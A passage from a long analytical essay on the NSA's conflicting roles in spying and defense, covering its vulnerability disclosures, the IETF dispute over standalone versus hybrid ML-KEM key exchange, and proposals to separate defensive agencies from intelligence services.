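The NSA sometimes helped by vouching for other people's work. Landau describes a 1995 meeting of the standards body ANSI at which employees of RSA Data Security were casting doubt on elliptic-curve cryptography, a rival to their product. An NSA representative left to make a phone call and returned to say that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. NSA staff rarely spoke at such meetings, and the statement settled the argument in favor of elliptic curves.

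During the competition to choose AES, the NSA debated submitting a cipher but decided to test the other entries for NIST instead. The five finalists were the entries that private cryptographers thought strongest, and two Belgians designed the winner. In 2005 the NSA also approved Suite B, a set of public algorithms for encrypting messages, agreeing keys, signing and hashing. It meant Suite B to serve police and firefighters as well as temporary military allies. George told Landau in 2010 that emergency workers should be able to buy such equipment "at the mall, at Radio Shack". The agency understood that criminals could buy it too, so in this case it accepted a real loss of surveillance capability.

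But the NSA was promoting Dual EC in the same years. It could sincerely support AES and still expect to read the traffic of any router that used AES with keys generated by Dual EC.

### Flaws that agencies reported

In January 2020 Microsoft patched CVE-2020-0601, a flaw that the NSA had found in how Windows checks certificates. Computers use certificates to confirm that a website or a software update is genuine. In an elliptic-curve certificate, the public key is a point Q = dG, where d is the signer's secret number and G is a starting point fixed by a standard. Windows checked that Q belonged to an authority it trusted, but did not check that the certificate used the standard G. As with Dual EC, whoever chose the points could know the secret number relating them. An attacker could declare that G was Q itself and use 1 as the secret number, since 1 × Q = Q. Windows would then accept the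 attacker's signature as the authority's.

The flaw affected Windows 10 and two recent server versions. ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) reported that federal agencies had ten days to install the patch. TechTarget's *NSA reports flaw in Windows cryptography core* (2020) suggested that the NSA might be changing course after years of criticism that it hoarded flaws. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, called the agency's openness "part of building trust", according to Bekker (2020). The NSA had reported flaws to Microsoft before, but this was the first time it had accepted public credit.

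This may be the best public example of the NSA giving up a flaw that its spies could have used. An agency that can intercept a target's connections would have found it very useful to impersonate websites and software makers. But Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* notes that nobody outside the agency knew how long it had waited to tell Microsoft. It also reports that NSA experts especially scrutinize software the government plans to use, including Windows.

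In April 2021, Microsoft patched four serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and credited the NSA with finding two of them, according to SecurityWeek's *MS Patch Tuesday*. An NSA spokesperson said the agency had found the flaws recently and started the disclosure process once it did, according to FCW's *Microsoft patches new Exchange CVEs, credits NSA with discovery* (2021). Control of a mail server is valuable to a spy, but these flaws were unlikely to stay secret. A month earlier, Microsoft had announced that a group based in China was exploiting four other Exchange flaws, and federal civilian agencies had been ordered to update their servers or disconnect them. Microsoft's own staff were also finding Exchange flaws at the time.

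Britain's NCSC disclosed BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows, two years after WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, so its staff knew how much harm such a flaw could do. GCHQ may have used the flaw before the NCSC disclosed it.

Recent examples are less informative. In July 2026 the NSA joined American, Japanese and Dutch agencies in publishing advice on how software suppliers should handle reports of flaws (NSA, 2026). The advice may well be useful, but it doesn't require the NSA to disclose any flaws it knows about. The solution of the elliptic-curve seed mystery that October is better evidence, because it made it much less plausible that NIST's curves were deliberately weakened.

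### SELinux and Ghidra

The NSA has also given away security software. In 2000 it released SELinux, an addition to the Linux operating system that limits what each program may do. Linux's developers included it in the standard version three years later. If an attacker takes over the program that runs a router's settings page, for example, SELinux can stop that program from reading the keys to a hospital's private network. Android phones also use SELinux, so it can hinder the NSA's own hackers.

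In 2019, the NSA released Ghidra, a tool for studying programs whose source code isn't public. It translates a finished program into code closer to what the programmers wrote. Defenders can use it to examine malicious software, though it can also help attackers look for flaws.

The NSA published the source code of both tools, so outsiders can inspect and change them. They may not find every flaw, but they don't have to assume the agency meant well, as they had to with SHA-1 in 1995.

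### When agencies help

The table compares the main repairs and disclosures. The ratings are judgments from the public record, since the agencies haven't published their own assessments.

| Weakness | Government systems at risk? | Value to spies | Likely discovery by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor S-boxes in DES | Yes | Low if the short key already gave a way in | Likely eventually |
| SHA-0 | Yes | Modest, mainly for forgery | High |
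| Windows certificates | Yes | High | Unknown |
| Exchange | Yes | High | High |
| BlueKeep | Yes | High | Unknown, perhaps already found |

The only condition that all five cases clearly share is that the government itself was exposed. But that can't be sufficient, because the flaw behind ETERNALBLUE also exposed American military computers, and the NSA kept it secret for about five years. Low value to spies doesn't explain the five cases either, since three would have been attractive to any intelligence agency.

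The chance that others would find the weakness may explain more. Landau gives an older example in which the Soviets were already exploiting a weakness, so keeping quiet would have protected only their spying. In the 1970s, the NSA warned IBM that Soviet agents were systematically listening to its executives on the company's private microwave network.

Policy may also have changed. The three software disclosures all came after the theft of ETERNALBLUE, the WannaCry attack and the new American rules of 2017. Three cases are too few to tell whether the agencies had become more cautious or had found flaws that were easier to give up.

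These cases are also not a fair sample, because agencies choose which disclosures to publicize. Neuberger's remark about building trust shows that publicity was part of the purpose of the 2020 disclosure. Suppose an agency finds 100 flaws, reports the 80 its spies don't want, and takes public credit for the three most alarming. Outsiders would see those three disclosures and learn nothing about the 20 flaws the agency kept.

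But secrecy hides helpful acts too. The NSA reported flaws to Microsoft for years without credit, and it let people suspect the DES S-boxes long after it could have cleared its name. Leaks tend to reveal hacking tools because thieves and journalists look for them. The public record on DES and SHA-0 is less skewed, since independent cryptographers tested both without the agency's permission.

### Which claims the helpful cases refute

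These cases are strong evidence against the view that the NSA's protective work is only a cover story. Bernstein could answer that a convincing cover has to include some real help. But an agency seeking a good reputation would hardly have repaired SHA-0 without explanation or kept the reasons for the S-boxes' design secret for nearly 20 years, because both decisions made people more suspicious.

These cases are compatible with the claim that the NSA sabotages some standards, because Dual EC and AES came from the same period. They suggest a narrower claim, that the agency removes weaknesses anyone could exploit and sometimes plants or preserves ones it expects only it can exploit. That would explain why DES had strong S-boxes but a short key, and why the agency supported both AES and Dual EC. It doesn't explain every case, since nobody has found a weakness in AES that only the NSA could exploit.

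The claim that joint agencies lean toward offense in doubtful cases also still stands. The Windows certificate flaw would count against it if the NSA reported the flaw to Microsoft before using it for long. The agency could help settle this by publishing the date it found the flaw, which could hardly endanger an operation now that the patch is more than six years old.

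## Distrust of NSA advice on post-quantum encryption

Outsiders took about 15 years to learn why DES had such odd S-boxes, and seven to learn that Dual EC probably had a backdoor. They are now trying to judge NSA advice on post-quantum encryption while it still matters. Websites are changing how they agree encryption keys, because a large quantum computer could break the current method. Most of those that have changed use a hybrid, which keeps the current method and adds a new one called ML-KEM. The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone for the government systems it oversees. Bernstein regards that preference as another attempt to weaken a standard, and since April 2025 he has fought it in the body that writes the internet's technical standards.

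### Why present key exchange is at risk

Most key exchange today uses the same arithmetic as Dual EC. Suppose a patient's browser and a hospital's server use the small curve from the earlier Dual EC example. The browser picks the secret number 2 and sends 2Q, which is (6, 3). The server picks 3 and sends 3Q, which is (10, 6). The browser doubles 3Q and the server triples 2Q, so both get 6Q, which is (16, 13), and make a key from it. An eavesdropper sees the two points they send, but on a curve of realistic size she can't work out either secret number.

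In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the browser's secret number. It would calculate xQ + y(6, 3) for an enormous number of pairs x and y at once. Because (6, 3) is 2Q, the result stays the same whenever y rises by 1 and x falls by 2. A quantum computer can detect this repetition, and the amount by which x falls is the secret number. A similar method breaks RSA.

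Nobody is known to have a quantum computer large enough to break a real key. But an intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once it has such a computer, so the danger already exists for anything that must stay secret for decades, such as a patient's medical history.

### How ML-KEM and hybrids work

NIST (2024) published ML-KEM as one of its first three post-quantum standards. With ML-KEM, a browser sends a public key to a server, the server encrypts a random number with that key, and both sides derive a shared secret from the number.

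A toy version with arithmetic modulo 97 shows the idea. The browser publishes the number 41. It keeps a small secret, 3, adds a small error, 1, and publishes 41 × 3 + 1 = 124, which is 27 modulo 97. To send a single bit, the server picks some small numbers of its own, here 2, −1 and 1, and sends two results:

- 41 × 2 − 1 = 81
- 27 × 2 + 1 + 48 = 103, which is 6 modulo 97

The server adds 48, about half of 97, to send the bit 1, and adds nothing to send the bit 0. The browser calculates 6 − 3 × 81 = −237, which is 54 modulo 97. That is close to 48, so the bit is 1. If the server had sent a 0, the browser would have got 6, which is close to 0.

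The small errors do little harm to the browser, but they stop an eavesdropper from recovering the secret by simple division. She could still guess a single secret number, so ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, hides 768 small secret numbers in 768 sums modulo 3,329. Finding them amounts to finding very close neighbors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has published a practical way to do that on any kind of computer. ML-KEM's lattices are "structured", meaning the numbers in the sums repeat in a pattern. The pattern keeps keys short but might help an attacker.

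A hybrid runs both methods in the same connection. TLS joins the elliptic-curve secret to the ML-KEM secret, hashes the result, and derives the encryption key from the hash. Someone who learns only one secret still can't calculate the hash. In a *Document Action*, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves internet standards, describes the aim as security even if attackers defeat all but one of the component methods.

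### Four cases

The table shows what happens to a recorded connection, assuming that elliptic-curve cryptography is secure against ordinary computers and that any attack that breaks ML-KEM can run on an ordinary computer.

| Attacker's computer | ML-KEM | Elliptic curves alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Holds | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Ordinary | Broken | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
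| Quantum | Holds | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Quantum | Broken | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The hybrid is more secure than ML-KEM alone only if someone has broken ML-KEM with an ordinary computer and the attacker has no quantum computer. Uri Blumenthal (2025) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, uses this as his main argument against hybrids. People are hurrying to adopt ML-KEM because they fear that spies are recording traffic to decrypt with a future quantum computer, and the elliptic-curve layer doesn't protect against that.

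The table is right, but it leaves out when the data would be exposed. Suppose an eavesdropper records a patient's encrypted file in 2027, somebody breaks ML-KEM in 2030, and the eavesdropper gets a quantum computer in 2040. ML-KEM alone would expose the file in 2030, while the hybrid would protect it until 2040. Blumenthal (2026) replied to John Mattsson, a security architect at Ericsson, that if data must stay secret beyond the arrival of quantum computers, it matters less when in its lifetime somebody reads it. That may be true of a spy's identity, but most patients would be glad to have their files kept private for another ten years.

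Mattsson also pointed out that the older layer protects against programming mistakes in new ML-KEM software and against side channels, such as timing differences that leak a key. Such flaws are probably more likely than a mathematical break. Quantum computers may also be expensive to run at first. Bernstein imagines one that breaks a thousand elliptic-curve keys for a billion dollars. At a million dollars a key, the older layer would still protect most people's traffic if ML-KEM were broken.

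### What the NSA asks for

The NSA's rules for systems that handle national security information are called CNSA 2.0, short for Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite. They specify ML-KEM-1024, the largest size of ML-KEM, for key exchange. Deirdre Connolly, who wrote the proposal for using ML-KEM alone in TLS, told the TLS mailing list in October 2025 that CNSA 2.0 doesn't support hybrids in general.

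The NSA does not quite ban hybrids. Bernstein quotes official CNSA 2.0 documents as saying that hybrids "may be allowed or required due to protocol standards". But he also quotes an NSA employee who wrote that the agency was looking for products that support standalone ML-KEM-1024, and that one compliant product would be enough to start the approved list. This documents the agency's preference for standalone ML-KEM, but its motive is only suspected.

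NIST's civilian rules are more relaxed. NIST accepts a combined key as long as one of the methods behind it is approved, so a hybrid with ML-KEM qualifies. It confirmed its wider plans in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, but hybrid key exchange can still get the certification that federal buyers require.

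### Bernstein's case for keeping the old layer

Bernstein's best example, which he recounts on cr.yp.to, is the post-quantum method SIKE. Google and Cloudflare tested it in a hybrid with elliptic-curve encryption on tens of millions of real connections. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE completely with ordinary computers. Anyone who had recorded those connections could then undo the SIKE layer, but the elliptic-curve layer still protected the data.

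He adds that researchers have broken 48 percent of the 69 entries in the first round of NIST's competition. That figure exaggerates the danger to ML-KEM, because the competition was meant to weed out weak entries and ML-KEM survived. The break of SIKE is more worrying, because SIKE had also survived years of study, although NIST never made it a standard.

The extra protection from X25519, the usual elliptic-curve method, adds 32 bytes to a 1,184-byte ML-KEM-768 key and another 32 to the server's 1,088-byte reply. Bernstein calculates that a home internet connection costing $75 a month, with a limit of 1.2 terabytes, could carry about 537 million ML-KEM exchanges, and that the computing for X25519 in all of them would cost about two cents. He estimates that the hybrid would take only about 3 percent longer even on a very small processor with a slow connection.

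These are his own estimates, and he is a designer of X25519. But the sizes are easy to check, and they make cost savings look like a poor reason to drop the old layer.

### What supporters of standalone ML-KEM answer

Blumenthal largely concedes the point about speed. He objects that a hybrid needs a second body of code, which gives attackers more places to look for mistakes. The worry is fair in principle, because a memory error in the elliptic-curve code could let an attacker take over the whole program, but browsers and servers already contain that code. Andrey Jivsov, another participant in the TLS discussions, observed that since TLS already has hybrids, a standalone option adds one more thing to maintain. The complexity argument is stronger for a device that will never need elliptic curves.

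Both sides also cite the NSA's own practice. Its program for protecting classified data with commercial products uses two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. Mattsson and Bernstein cite this in support of using two layers. Blumenthal replies that the rule requires different vendors, not different algorithms, because its purpose is to keep data safe if one product has a bug. Even if Blumenthal is right, the NSA protects its own secrets against such bugs in a way that a hospital using only ML-KEM would not.

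Other supporters don't claim that standalone ML-KEM is better. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, stresses that the proposal only describes how to use ML-KEM alone for those who have chosen to. It would be an informational document, not a standard, and the official register of TLS options would mark standalone ML-KEM "N" under "Recommended", while the main hybrid gets a "Y". OpenSSL supports both but enables only the hybrid by default, so people at both ends of a connection have to change their settings to use ML-KEM alone. Dukhovni thinks blocking the document would delay its users a little and damage the standards body's reputation.

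Current use supports him. Antipov reported in *ML-KEM* in December 2026 that the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 carries up to two thirds of the human traffic on Cloudflare's network. If the public web keeps this default, the NSA's preference will hardly affect most patients and hospitals.

### How purchasing can turn an option into a requirement

Bernstein answers that buyers can force an option on people who would never have chosen it. He quotes a Cisco employee who explained that some customers think ML-KEM alone is the right choice, and that Cisco will build it because it is "what they're willing to buy". Bernstein thinks most purchasing managers will see only that a document is an RFC, part of the IETF's published series, and never look at the "N".

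Other governments may follow the American one. Lee (2026) reports in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, said it planned to cite the document when recommending standalone ML-KEM. Standards bodies for mobile phones and Wi-Fi have also asked for a stable text to refer to.

The history of Dual EC makes this concern hard to dismiss. Dual EC was also optional, yet it reached ordinary products through RSA's default settings and possibly through the Pentagon's purchasing. This is good evidence that an optional algorithm can still come into use, but it isn't evidence that ML-KEM is unsafe.

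One stated reason for the TLS document also proved weak. The February 2026 version by Connolly (2026) listed "regulatory frameworks that require standalone post-quantum key establishment" as a use. Ben Schwartz of Meta asked which frameworks those were. Andrei Popov of Microsoft pointed him to a paper by an NSA employee and a Canadian list of recommended algorithms. Bernstein objected that neither was a regulation. By September the draft no longer contained the sentence.

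### German and French advice

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, advises users to combine ML-KEM with an established method. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives much the same advice for the first years of the transition and expects the combination to become optional from around 2030. Both agencies make an exception for signatures built from hash functions, because cryptographers understand their security much better.

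Neither the German nor the French agency collects signals intelligence, which other services handle. Defenders may be more likely to recommend hybrids when they work separately from spies, but two agencies are too few to prove a pattern. The difference could also have an innocent explanation. The NSA has to plan for military equipment that stays in service for decades, and moving to a hybrid now means moving again when elliptic curves become useless.

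### The fight in the TLS working group

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write the internet's standards, says it doesn't decide by voting. The chairs of a working group read the messages on its mailing list and judge whether there is "rough consensus". Someone who disagrees can complain to an area director, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB).

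The TLS group considered Connolly's document four times. Most of the counts below come from Bernstein.

| Call | For | Against | What the chairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, to take up the document | 22, two with conditions | 7 | Consensus |
| November 2025, to publish it | Not given | At least 8 | No consensus to publish it as it stood |
| February 2026, to publish it | 21 | 22 | The author must deal with more issues |
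| June 24 to July 8, 2026, to publish it | A majority | A minority | Rough consensus |

Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, counted the April 2025 messages as 23 in favor, 6 against and 1 undecided. Bernstein explains on cr.yp.to that his count differs because Wouters listed Thomas Bellebaum as undecided, although Bellebaum had written that he wouldn't support the document, and counted Connolly, who had never stated a position. Bernstein seems to be right about both, but supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one in either count. That could count as rough consensus, depending on whether the group had answered the objections.

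The evenly split count of February 2026 comes from Bernstein (2026), and the chairs published no figures of their own. In their March statement, which Bernstein reproduces on cr.yp.to, they mentioned "issues" for the author to address but did not say how many people opposed publication altogether.

Bernstein's appeals did not succeed. The IESG replied to the first in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). It found no failure of process by the area directors and declined to rule on the consensus itself. After a second appeal, the IESG (2025) decided that the question of consensus was still open and asked Wouters to answer it. Wouters, who had already said publicly that the consensus was clear, agreed with the chairs, replying within hours according to Bernstein.

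The IAB denied a further appeal in June 2026. Opponents of the document then quoted the board's remark that Wouters "did not accurately describe the record" of the April 2025 call. The board clarified, in a statement reproduced in the same mailing-list thread, that its criticism was narrow and that it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion. So the official record supports Bernstein's complaint about the description of the call, but not his larger charge that the process was corrupt.

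By the time of the June call, both sides had brought in more people. In *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), Bernstein names six NSA employees who supported publication. Lee says that one of them, Mike Jenkins, had never written to the list before. Another participant replied that Jenkins had attended IETF meetings for years. Lee's own message linked to instructions for taking part, and Dukhovni complained that public campaigns for quick "votes" had undermined the call. Lee also reports that the chairs had put Bernstein under moderation over a copyright notice in his messages, which could delay his posts by up to two working days.

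Bernstein tends to count anyone whose employer has military contracts as being on the NSA's side, including people at Google, Microsoft and Ericsson. This goes beyond the evidence. Those companies sell mostly to civilians, and Rich Salz, another participant, lists several respected engineers outside the agencies who supported the document, including David Benjamin, who works on Google's encryption library. Mattsson, whose employer Bernstein also lists, gave the document conditional support but argued for the value of hybrids.

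On July 19, co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among earlier participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked how they had arrived at this. Salowey answered that the messages were public and that the chairs would not release further analysis.

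Filtering out newcomers was reasonable after the campaigns, and it may have excluded some NSA employees along with Lee's readers. Nobody can check, because the chairs never said whom they had counted. Ivezic thinks the group's decision was defensible but also criticizes the chairs for not disclosing this.

The chairs requested publication on July 28, and two days later the IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until August 13. Melnikov rated the document "Ready" in a security review, *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*. But the IESG's list of decisions (2026) shows no approval up to August 25, and Connolly (2026) was still revising the draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, in September.

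Meanwhile, the IESG approved the hybrid as a proposed standard on June 18. On July 8 it approved an informational document on using ML-DSA, NIST's related signature method, without pairing it with an older method. People had raised much the same objections to that document, according to the IETF's *Document Action*, so the objections may not stop standalone ML-KEM either.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

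On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that an internal version of Claude had produced. Three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth described a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than previously thought possible.

For a problem of size n, an exponential method may need about 2ⁿ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one may need about n to the power log₂ n. If n is 1,000, that is roughly 10³⁰¹ steps against 10³⁰. These numbers illustrate the difference and are not estimates of the steps Anthropic's attack needs. How much a quasi-polynomial attack endangers a real cipher depends on whether it applies to the exact problem the cipher uses, and on the constants the formula leaves out.

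A panel of cryptographers examined the papers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, expected it to improve, and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum methods. NIST announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. (The warning that officials gave that week about ciphers now in use concerned separate, unpublished discoveries.)

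The attack doesn't prove that Bernstein was right about hybrids. If somebody extends it to ML-KEM, the elliptic-curve layer won't help, because an attacker with a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could presumably also break that layer with Shor's algorithm. Protection against that attacker would require combining ML-KEM with a post-quantum method that doesn't rely on lattices, such as McEliece, a 1978 system based on error-correcting codes.

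The attack supports Bernstein's case only indirectly. It shows that experts' understanding of structured lattices can change suddenly, which should make people a little less sure that no ordinary computer will ever break ML-KEM. Nobody knows how much less sure, particularly as three of the four papers suggested the opposite.

### Telling honest advice from slanted advice

If the NSA could secretly break ML-KEM, it would want everyone to drop the elliptic-curve layer. It might also want this if it trusted ML-KEM and wanted its suppliers to change their equipment only once.

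The design of ML-KEM makes sabotage less plausible. Each key comes with its own freshly generated set of public numbers instead of relying on fixed points as Dual EC did, so there is no obvious place for a master key. The NSA could still know a mathematical attack that others don't, but American secrets will depend on ML-KEM-1024, and China might discover the same attack. The agency could avoid that danger only if its attack worked on the smaller sizes of ML-KEM and not on ML-KEM-1024, the largest. Nobody has evidence of such an arrangement, which would resemble the agency's apparent plan for DES.

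A detail in NIST's version of ML-KEM shows how ambiguous even a technical change can be. The browser recovers the exact random number that the server encrypted. The original designers hashed that number first, so that nobody would see raw output from the server's random number generator. NIST removed the step, reasoning that its standard already requires an approved generator. Dual EC was once an approved generator, and raw output is what an attacker needs to exploit it. Connolly's draft now warns about this and cites the research on Dual EC. NIST's explanation is plausible, and the change is harmless with a sound generator, but cryptographers who remember the 2007 revision of Dual EC can hardly be blamed for noticing. (Hybrids have the same problem, since they use the same ML-KEM.)

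Outsiders can judge the reasons people give in public more easily than their motives. When asked which regulations required standalone ML-KEM, they could find that the claim was unsupported. They can also add up the extra bytes and processor time that a hybrid needs, which are small. On that evidence, dropping the old layer is poor advice for a hospital, whether or not the person giving it is honest.

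Distrust is also easier to act on here than it was with NIST's elliptic curves, which doubters had to avoid altogether. Someone who distrusts the NSA's advice on ML-KEM can still use ML-KEM alongside X25519, which adds 32 bytes in each direction.

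## Whether separating the two jobs protects defense

Reformers think governments can reduce the conflict between spying and protection by changing who reports to whom and how officials write standards. The US government has had a detailed plan for this since 2013 but did the opposite of what the plan mainly proposed.

The plan came from the President's Review Group, whose five members included a former deputy director of the CIA. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013) recommended that the NSA collect foreign intelligence and do little else. Its protective arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, would become a separate agency in the Department of Defense and no longer report through intelligence officials. The group would have preferred to move it to the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist taking it out of the defense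 budget.

The panel worried that spies would oppose patches that closed their own way into a system, and it supported Anderson's point that attackers get more credit than defenders. It had access to secrets that Anderson lacked, but it described no particular case. It found that outside experts doubted the NSA's commitment to defense and hoped a new agency could win back their trust. It accepted that people learn from both breaking and protecting systems, and said the two agencies would have to keep sharing what they knew.

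### What became of the panel's advice

| What the panel wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A separate protective agency | The NSA merged its two sides in 2016 |
| Different heads for the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for fighting on computer networks | One general still leads both |
| Senate confirmation of the NSA's director, and perhaps a civilian in the job | The Senate confirmed the present director, who is a general |
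| A promise not to undermine encryption standards or commercial software | Obama barely mentioned encryption in his reply |
| Quick repair of most zero-days, and only brief use of the rest | The 2017 rules favor disclosure but set no time limit |

The White House ruled out separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command before the panel's report was final (emptywheel, *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation*, 2016). Obama responded to the panel in a speech in January 2014. In press commentary collected by Benton (2014), critics complained that he had touched on almost none of the technical advice.

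The government followed the panel's advice on zero-days more closely than its other advice. The panel wanted the National Security Council's staff to run a review that included departments such as Commerce and Energy, and the 2017 rules provide for one. But the panel would have allowed the use of a zero-day only briefly and "in rare instances". Under the present rules, a board can keep the flaw in the hospital's router secret for five years by renewing its decision every January.

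### The NSA's reorganizations

Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between its spying and protective sides, according to Fortune (2016). His reorganization, NSA21, moved the operational staff of both into a single Directorate of Operations. NSA (2016) said both core missions "remain unchanged". Volz (2016), in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations*, pointed out that the presidential panel had recommended separating the two sides.

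In CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, the historian Matthew Aid said the NSA's spying directorate was about twice the size of the protective one, and that protection was "being demoted". Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, accepted that a large unit can overwhelm a small one. But he thought the merger was necessary because friends and enemies now share one global network, and he expected it to make the spies' managers answer for defensive failures too.

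Richard George, who had defended Dual EC, said that technical staff on the two sides had always worked "hand-in-hand". That is hard to reconcile with Rogers's walls of granite. If Rogers was right, more than 60 years in the same agency had not produced the sharing that supporters of joint agencies promise. If George was right, the defensive staff already had the spies' knowledge, so they gained little from the merger and lost their own leadership.

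Three years later, the NSA gave its defenders a leader again. The NSA's *Strengthening the Front Line* (2019) announced a Cybersecurity Directorate that would combine foreign intelligence with cyber defense. Its head, Anne Neuberger, had been deputy director of operations and now reported directly to the NSA's director. In January 2020, three months after the directorate opened, the NSA took public credit for reporting the Windows certificate flaw. Giving defenders a senior chief may therefore help even without a separate agency, though the new directorate also had an obvious reason to publicize its work.

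The NSA is changing its structure again. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the director, General Joshua Rudd, is replacing the directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources expect the NSA's elite hackers to join the global intelligence center, which would again put them under a different chief from the defenders. The sources also say that many current and former officials consider the 2016 merger a failure because it caused bureaucratic confusion, but that doesn't show that the merger harmed defense.

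Rudd's main aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, and it is unclear how the hospital in Ohio will fare under that priority. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA when it created the Cybersecurity Directorate, told Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, that success would depend on execution. Still, the NSA is keeping its protective job. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed a policy that named its director national manager for the security of national security systems, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

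### What went wrong at NIST

NIST was already separate from the NSA, but it still put Dual EC into a standard. In 2014 it asked seven outsiders to find out why, including Vint Cerf of Google, the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. NIST published their individual reports that July.

Felten found that NIST had no elliptic curve experts on its staff. It had contributed other generators to the same standard and spent its limited time on those. When researchers raised the possibility of a backdoor, NIST's staff decided there probably wasn't one, because they trusted the NSA. One of them told the reviewers that they should have asked instead whether a standard should include any algorithm that *could* have a backdoor. By 2014, more than 50 certified cryptographic modules contained Dual EC.

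NIST's case is the best evidence that separation can leave defenders knowing less. NIST could have said no to the NSA, but it didn't know enough to do so with confidence. The agency the presidential panel proposed would have been in a much better position, because it would have started with the NSA's own defenders.

NIST's advisory committee told it to hire more specialists, involve outside cryptographers more, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Cerf wrote that NIST must not be subject to "any kind of coercion or veto". The 1989 agreement between the agencies had nearly given the NSA a veto, because NIST could not act on a disputed matter until higher officials settled it. A new agreement in 2010 dropped that clause, but the joint working group still had to review new security techniques before the public saw them.

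NIST withdrew Dual EC, hired an elliptic-curve expert and began requiring its standards to acknowledge everything the NSA had contributed. It also published a formal response to the committee (NIST, 2015). These changes make it easier for outsiders to see where the NSA has been involved, but not what it wanted, because the NSA can still advise NIST in private meetings. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, although Representative Alan Grayson had proposed removing that requirement.

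### Germany, France and Britain

Germany's BSI, which opened in 1991, grew out of the cipher office of the country's foreign intelligence service and now belongs to the interior ministry. France created ANSSI in 2009 under the prime minister's office and left foreign spying to another service. Britain instead put the NCSC inside GCHQ while opening part of its work to the public. The foreword to Hannigan (2019), the former GCHQ director's account of the NCSC, calls this the "most crucial decision".

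The clearest visible difference is that the German and French agencies recommend hybrids and the NSA does not. Canada's joint agency also planned to recommend ML-KEM alone, but it works so closely with the NSA that the two hardly count as independent cases.

If anything, the record on software flaws favors joint agencies. The best-known public rules for deciding whether to disclose flaws come from the United States, Britain and Canada, which all have joint agencies. This may only mean that those agencies were under more pressure to explain themselves. Without counts of the flaws that German and French spies keep secret, nobody can say whether computer users in Germany and France are safer than those in countries with joint agencies.

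Giving defense its own agency also doesn't stop a government's offensive work. German intelligence still co-owned Crypto AG when the BSI opened, and kept its stake for about two more years. Separation doesn't make the defenders fully independent either. The ministry that oversees the BSI also oversees federal police who hack suspects' devices. In 2021, the parties forming a new German government promised to make the BSI more independent.

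It is harder to tell what the BSI and ANSSI lose by being separate from intelligence agencies. No public case shows either of them missing an attack that a joint agency would have caught, but such a case would probably be secret. Both are far larger than NIST's cryptography group, so they can judge most advice for themselves, but they can't learn about a flaw that a separate intelligence agency has decided not to mention.

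### What other remedies would have prevented

The table gives rough judgments on whether each remedy would have prevented four known problems.

| Problem | Separate defenders | Review required by law | Constants explained in public | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short key in DES | Possibly | No | No | Possibly |
| Dual EC | Possibly | No | Yes | Probably |
| Loss of ETERNALBLUE | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
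| Suspicion of NIST's elliptic curves | No | No | Yes | Probably |

A separate defensive agency might have helped with Dual EC, because the NSA's protective role made the random number generator look respectable to companies such as RSA. A generator from an agency that only spied would have looked much more suspicious, and NIST could have asked the defensive agency about elliptic curves instead of the NSA.

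In May 2017, days after WannaCry, members of Congress from both parties introduced the PATCH Act. The bill, which never passed, would have put the review of secret software flaws into law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair.

An earlier law of this kind might have mattered. The NSA seems to have started using ETERNALBLUE in about 2012, when agencies were still ignoring the review rules of 2010, and ignoring a statute would have been riskier. But officials who valued the intelligence as highly as the NSA did might have voted to keep the flaw secret anyway. A law that covered only flaws the government discovers also would not have applied to Dual EC.

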